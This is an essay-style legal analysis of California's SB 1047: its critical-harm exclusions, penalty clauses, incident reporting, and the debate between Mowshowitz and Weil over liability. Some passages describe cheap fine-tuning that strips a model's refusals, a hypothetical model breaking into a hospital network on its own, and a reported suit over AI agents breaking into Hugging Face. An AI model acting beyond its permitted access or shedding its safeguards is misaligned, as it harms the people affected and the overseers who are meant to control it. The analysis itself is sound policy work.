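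The second exclusion concerns harm from a covered model combined with other software, including other models. The harm counts only if the covered model added significantly to the other software's ability to cause it. This nearly answers Pope's question about malware. The email model has contributed little if the malware would do the same damage with a badly written email, but the developer has a weaker case if people open the attachment because the model's emails persuaded them.

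The last exclusion removes harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. Mowshowitz read it as requiring that the harm result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care, but the exclusion does not mention care. That requirement comes from the separate duty of reasonable care. If a model materially enabled an attack, creating the model usually did too, so this exclusion would rarely help a developer.

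Mowshowitz also went too far when he wrote that a model cannot have materially enabled a harm if there were "alternative means" of causing it. The first exclusion is much narrower, and it does not count other covered models as alternatives. In May, he had given a good reason not to count them. He imagined criminals who could have used a dangerous model from either of two companies, Acme and Zenith. If any alternative were a defense, each company could escape liability by saying that the criminals would otherwise have used the other's model. He insisted that the law had to be able to hold at least one of them liable.

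### A fine-tuned open model

Suppose a company releases the weights of a covered model it has trained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Someone spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning to remove the refusals. A criminal then uses the altered copy to plan an attack on a power grid, and the attack causes $600 million of damage.

Mowshowitz would hold the original company responsible for such a cheap fine-tune, despite the gap in the bill's definition of a derivative. If a court agreed, it would ask whether the model gave precise instructions for the attack, as (B) requires. It would then ask whether an ordinary person could have found the same instructions elsewhere, and whether they made a significant difference to the attack.

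If the harm met those conditions, the company's care in releasing the model would decide the case. Mowshowitz argued in May that developers of open models should assume malicious users will first remove the safeguards. A company would therefore have a weak defense if it had tested only the version with safeguards. If it had tested altered copies, found little danger and recorded the results, it would have a good defense even though the tests turned out to be wrong.

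If the criminal had used the same copy to write fake invoices, the case would normally fail at the start. A human would be directing the fraud, no infrastructure would be attacked, and only extraordinary losses could arguably fall under (D).

The case is harder when fine-tuning adds a dangerous ability that the original model lacked. The critic Nick Moran compared holding the original developer responsible to banning the sale of blank books because someone might write something dangerous in them. Mowshowitz replied that writing the book is most of the work, whereas a cheap fine-tune may add very little to what the developer built. He would ask whether the altered model helped much more than the training documents alone would have. He would accept the comparison with a blank book if the fine-tuning had cost about as much as the original training.

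Charles Foster raised a related problem, in which one developer releases a safe model, another releases an unsafe one, and a third person cheaply combines them. Foster thought the first developer was clearly not at fault. The exclusion for combined software largely resolves the problem, as long as the safe model did not materially add to what the unsafe one could do.

### The clarifications he asked for

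In May, Mowshowitz insisted that the definition was already clear enough, but he proposed several changes, two of them mostly to reassure people. The enrolled bill only partly addressed his concerns.

| Proposal in May | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Harm under (D) must be acute and concentrated, and must not be the diffuse downside of a capability that is beneficial on balance | No such condition, but "grave harms" replaces "threats" |
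| General gains in productivity, such as better payroll or email management, do not count as a hazardous capability | No such statement, but the model must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm |
| The comparison is with what someone could do using covered models known to be safe | No such comparison, but an exclusion for information available from sources other than covered models |

The later changes dealt with the payroll problem reasonably well, because a court would be unlikely to find that better bookkeeping was a material cause of a bomb. They did less about diffuse harm, since the enrolled bill contains neither the words "acute and concentrated" nor an exception for technology that does more good than harm. His proposal was also narrower than his own reading of (D), since it would have excluded even the scattered harms totaling billions of dollars that he thought might qualify.

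He therefore infers his reading of (D) from the paragraphs around it. In the Guide he quoted the clause without returning to the argument he had made in May. The inference is good for scams that people run with a model's help, and a court would probably have accepted it. It is weaker for scattered deaths, which may be as grave as any harm in the first three paragraphs and differ only in not happening all at once.

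## Whether smaller incidents could bring penalties

Under SB 1047, a developer could face civil penalties for a harm far smaller than a critical harm. The $500 million figure helped define what developers had to take reasonable care to prevent, but it did not appear in the penalty clause. Mowshowitz quoted that clause in the Guide, but some of his summaries treat critical harm as a condition for the penalty as well as for the duty of care.

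### Two versions in the Guide

In his shortest summary, Mowshowitz wrote that the Attorney General can fine a developer if its failure to take reasonable care "causes or materially enables critical harms". Otherwise, he wrote, "there's only injunctive relief", meaning court orders to fix or stop something. Near the end of the post, he repeated that there would be no civil penalties until after a critical harm. But in his list of the August changes, he wrote that penalties require "either actual harm or imminent risk", and he also mentioned imminent risk in his longer commentary on the clause.

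The longer version is closer to the text the California Legislature passed. Section 22606(a)(1) allowed a penalty for a violation that either caused death or bodily harm to another person, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The provision set no minimum amount of damage and did not mention critical harm.

The main limit on penalties is that the bill required a "violation". The Attorney General would have to show that the developer broke one of the bill's rules and that breaking it caused the harm or created the danger. A developer that had neglected its duties could therefore owe a penalty after a single death, but it would owe nothing, even after a $5 billion catastrophe, if it had met them all.

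Some smaller penalties did not require any harm. If the operator of a large computing cluster failed to check its biggest customers, it could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Mowshowitz worried that companies involved in training runs worth more than $100 million might choose to pay the fines rather than comply.

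### A stolen model

This example is a reading of the text, not settled law. Suppose a developer trains a covered model with $200 million of computing power. The bill required the developer to have reasonable cybersecurity in place before training, taking account of skilled, well-funded attackers. Instead, the developer leaves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected server. Thieves copy them, but nobody uses the stolen model to cause a critical harm.

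The developer has violated its security duty, which has led to a theft. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million. If it neglects security again and thieves steal the model again, the maximum for that violation is 30 percent, or $60 million. A court could order much less. The money would go to a state law enforcement fund, not to anyone the theft harmed.

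The caps depended on average cloud prices at the time of training, not on what the developer paid. A company that used its own chips and spent $120 million could still face a cap based on $200 million. For a model trained from scratch, the first cap would be above $10 million, because the bill did not cover cheaper models. A company that became a developer by fine-tuning someone else's model might argue that only its own computing costs counted, which could lower the cap to about $1 million.

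The developer's best defense is probably that the thieves stole its own property. The clause requires bodily harm to be "to another human", but it does not specify whose property must be affected. A court might still find it odd to fine the victim of a theft. The Attorney General could then argue that the stolen model was an imminent threat to public safety, which would depend on what it could do and who had it. That argument would be weak if a rival company had copied a fairly harmless model, and much stronger if a criminal group had one that could attack power grids.

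If the developer had taken reasonable precautions and a skilled attacker had got in anyway, it would owe nothing.

The security duty might also have allowed penalties for ordinary misuse. The duties to test a model and add safeguards concerned critical harm, but the required cybersecurity had to suit "the risks associated with the covered model". If a fraudster broke into a badly protected system and used the model to steal $3 million from pensioners, the Attorney General could argue that the poor security caused the theft. The developer would reply that the whole bill was about critical harms, so "risks" must mean the risks of those harms. That is a good reply, but it depends on a court reading the duty more narrowly than its wording.

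### The argument on the EA Forum

On the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers of the bill disagreed about its penalty clause. One had read a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, which described developers as liable if their system led to mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, but could not find any such condition in the clause. The other, who had read the bill three or four times, replied that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused more than $500 million of harm or if the developer had broken the bill's procedural rules, for example by faking its safety tests.

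The first reader objected that the bill created no separate liability for causing a critical harm. In the reader's view, a developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent one, even if none occurred. The reader borrowed an example from the venture capitalist Martin Casado, in which a self-driving car kills someone. If the company's safety plan was much worse than those of other companies, the reader suggested, perhaps the state could fine it 10 percent of its computing costs. The reader was not sure that the bill would cover self-driving cars, or that a court would accept the argument.

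The second reader answered that the company would at least have to be negligent about whether its system could cause $500 million of harm. The reader added that, without a critical harm, failing to take reasonable care would not be enough on its own to allow a suit for damages.

The first reader was right that the penalty clause has no $500 million minimum, and that even a catastrophe is not a violation by itself. But the second was probably right about the car, because a failure to test whether the model could help someone make nerve gas would not have caused the crash. Negligence law usually has a similar limit. Someone who hands a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody, but is not normally liable if the child drops the gun on a friend's toe.

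A different accident supports the first reader's case better. Suppose a developer never tests whether its model will break into computer systems on its own, and the model then breaks into a small hospital's network and disrupts it for a night. One patient dies and the repairs cost $2 million. This is far below a critical harm, but the penalty clause would probably apply because the same failure could have caused mass casualties at a larger target.

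On this reading, a small incident could bring a penalty if it came from a danger the developer should have guarded against because that danger could also cause a much larger harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court ever ruled on the question.

### Reporting an incident

A developer had to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

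- a model acts on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An event could therefore be reportable even if it caused no financial loss. The theft in the earlier example would be reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, but a chatbot insulting a customer would not be.

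Having to report an incident did not make the developer liable for it. Mowshowitz blurred this by describing an incident as one of these events that was the fault of a developer who had failed to take reasonable care. The definition does not require fault. If it did, developers would have to report an incident only if they decided they had been negligent, and the Attorney General would hear about far fewer incidents.

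Failing to report an incident was a violation, but the ordinary conditions for a penalty still applied. If a developer hid a theft for a month and no harm resulted, the Attorney General could ask for a court order but would probably get no penalty, unless the delay itself had put the public in imminent danger. If a prompt report would have let a power company block an attack, the developer could owe a penalty for the resulting damage.

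Mowshowitz thought the 72-hour deadline was reasonable because it is also the standard for reporting cybersecurity incidents. He contrasted it with AB 3211, another California bill from that year, which allowed only 24 hours for events he considered much less likely to be emergencies.

### Suits under existing law

Victims of smaller incidents did not need SB 1047 to sue, since Mowshowitz's point about existing negligence law applies to harms of any size. The $500 million threshold did not protect developers from such suits, because section 22606(e) left other laws in force and section 22608 preserved existing rights and remedies.

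Mowshowitz asked the bill's critics how it could be a major threat to the industry if it prohibited only what was already illegal. He concluded that a company that called the bill a ban on its business must have been planning to be careless and hoping nobody would hold it accountable.

This goes too far, because carelessness that hurts nobody is not normally grounds for a negligence suit. A developer that skipped its safety tests without causing harm would usually not be liable under existing negligence law, but under SB 1047 a court could have ordered it to run the tests. Even when harm occurs, California courts usually do not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses that had lost income because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. Someone who lost money to an AI-assisted crime might face the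 same obstacle, and would also have to show that the developer had a duty to guard against the criminal.

Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for deaths, injuries and damaged property. Even in those cases, he acknowledged that the bill would help plaintiffs, who could use the published safety plans and audits as evidence. He also cited Ketan Ramakrishnan's point that negligence law exists to deter carelessness, so writing the standard down can help even if the rule stays the same.

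In his May Q&A, Mowshowitz suggested that the bill might instead help developers by serving as a safe harbor, protecting companies that follow the rules from liability. He noted that industries often welcome regulation for this reason. Section 22608 of the final text rules out any such formal protection. A jury might well still be impressed by a developer that had published a good plan, followed it and passed its audits. But the same documents would hurt a developer that had ignored its plan or whose plan was worse than its competitors'.

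California has since used older laws to sue an AI developer. On November 16, 2026, its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which has a $500 million threshold. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant that the court finds responsible. At that rate, a single defendant's penalties would reach the $20 million cap in the example of the stolen model after 8,000 violations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered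 changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### Whether liability was too narrow

In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) supported the bill's precautions but thought it let developers escape liability too easily. He wanted strict liability, under which developers pay for the harm their models cause no matter how careful they were. He was writing about the spring version of the bill, but his main criticism applies at least as much to the final one.

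Weil's reason was that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe. If a harm happens because nobody had thought of the precaution that would have prevented it, the Attorney General will struggle to prove that the developer did anything wrong, so developers have little reason to look for new precautions. Under strict liability, they would have to pay for the harm even if they had done nothing wrong, so they would gain from finding ways to prevent it.

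Weil compared training such models to blasting and crop dusting, which the law treats as abnormally dangerous. Strict liability applies to an activity if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Very few companies train models on this scale, and Weil thought it hard to deny the risk if a model could plausibly do more than $500 million of damage and nobody knew how to make it safe. A court might instead consider use of the models, which is very common.

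Weil responded to the worry about innovation by arguing that a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable to build. This assumes the developer earns enough from the good the model does. A company that gives its model away may earn very little from other people's use of it, yet strict liability would make the company pay for the harm.

He also wanted small incidents to bring higher damages when they showed that a catastrophe had been reasonably likely. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns and more than any insurer would cover, so the threat of paying for it afterward does not deter developers enough. Suppose an incident does $1 million of damage, and the same failure had a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion of harm that the developer could not have paid for. The expected unpaid harm is $100 million, and Weil would set punitive damages to reflect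 it. He criticized the bill for basing civil penalties on training costs, which may have little to do with risk. He also proposed requiring developers of potentially dangerous models to buy liability insurance.

Punitive damages of that size would have been unlikely under the final text. It allowed punitive damages only under California's ordinary rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they would be a hundred times as large.

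Mowshowitz doubted that developers would prefer strict liability. That is a fair answer to someone who complains that reasonable care is too vague, but not to Weil, who wanted developers to carry more of the risk. Mowshowitz did share Weil's worry about waiting for a catastrophe. By then, he wrote, the developer might be unable to pay for the damage, the model might be on the internet and impossible to recall, or everyone might be dead. He still supported the bill for its transparency.

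Mowshowitz's regret came partly from the penalty clause as he summarized it. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty without a critical harm, either after one death or when a violation put the public in imminent danger. But the clause was weaker than the spring text, which required neither harm nor imminent risk. Under the later clause, a developer that skipped its safety tests but hurt nobody and posed no immediate threat would have faced a court order at most.
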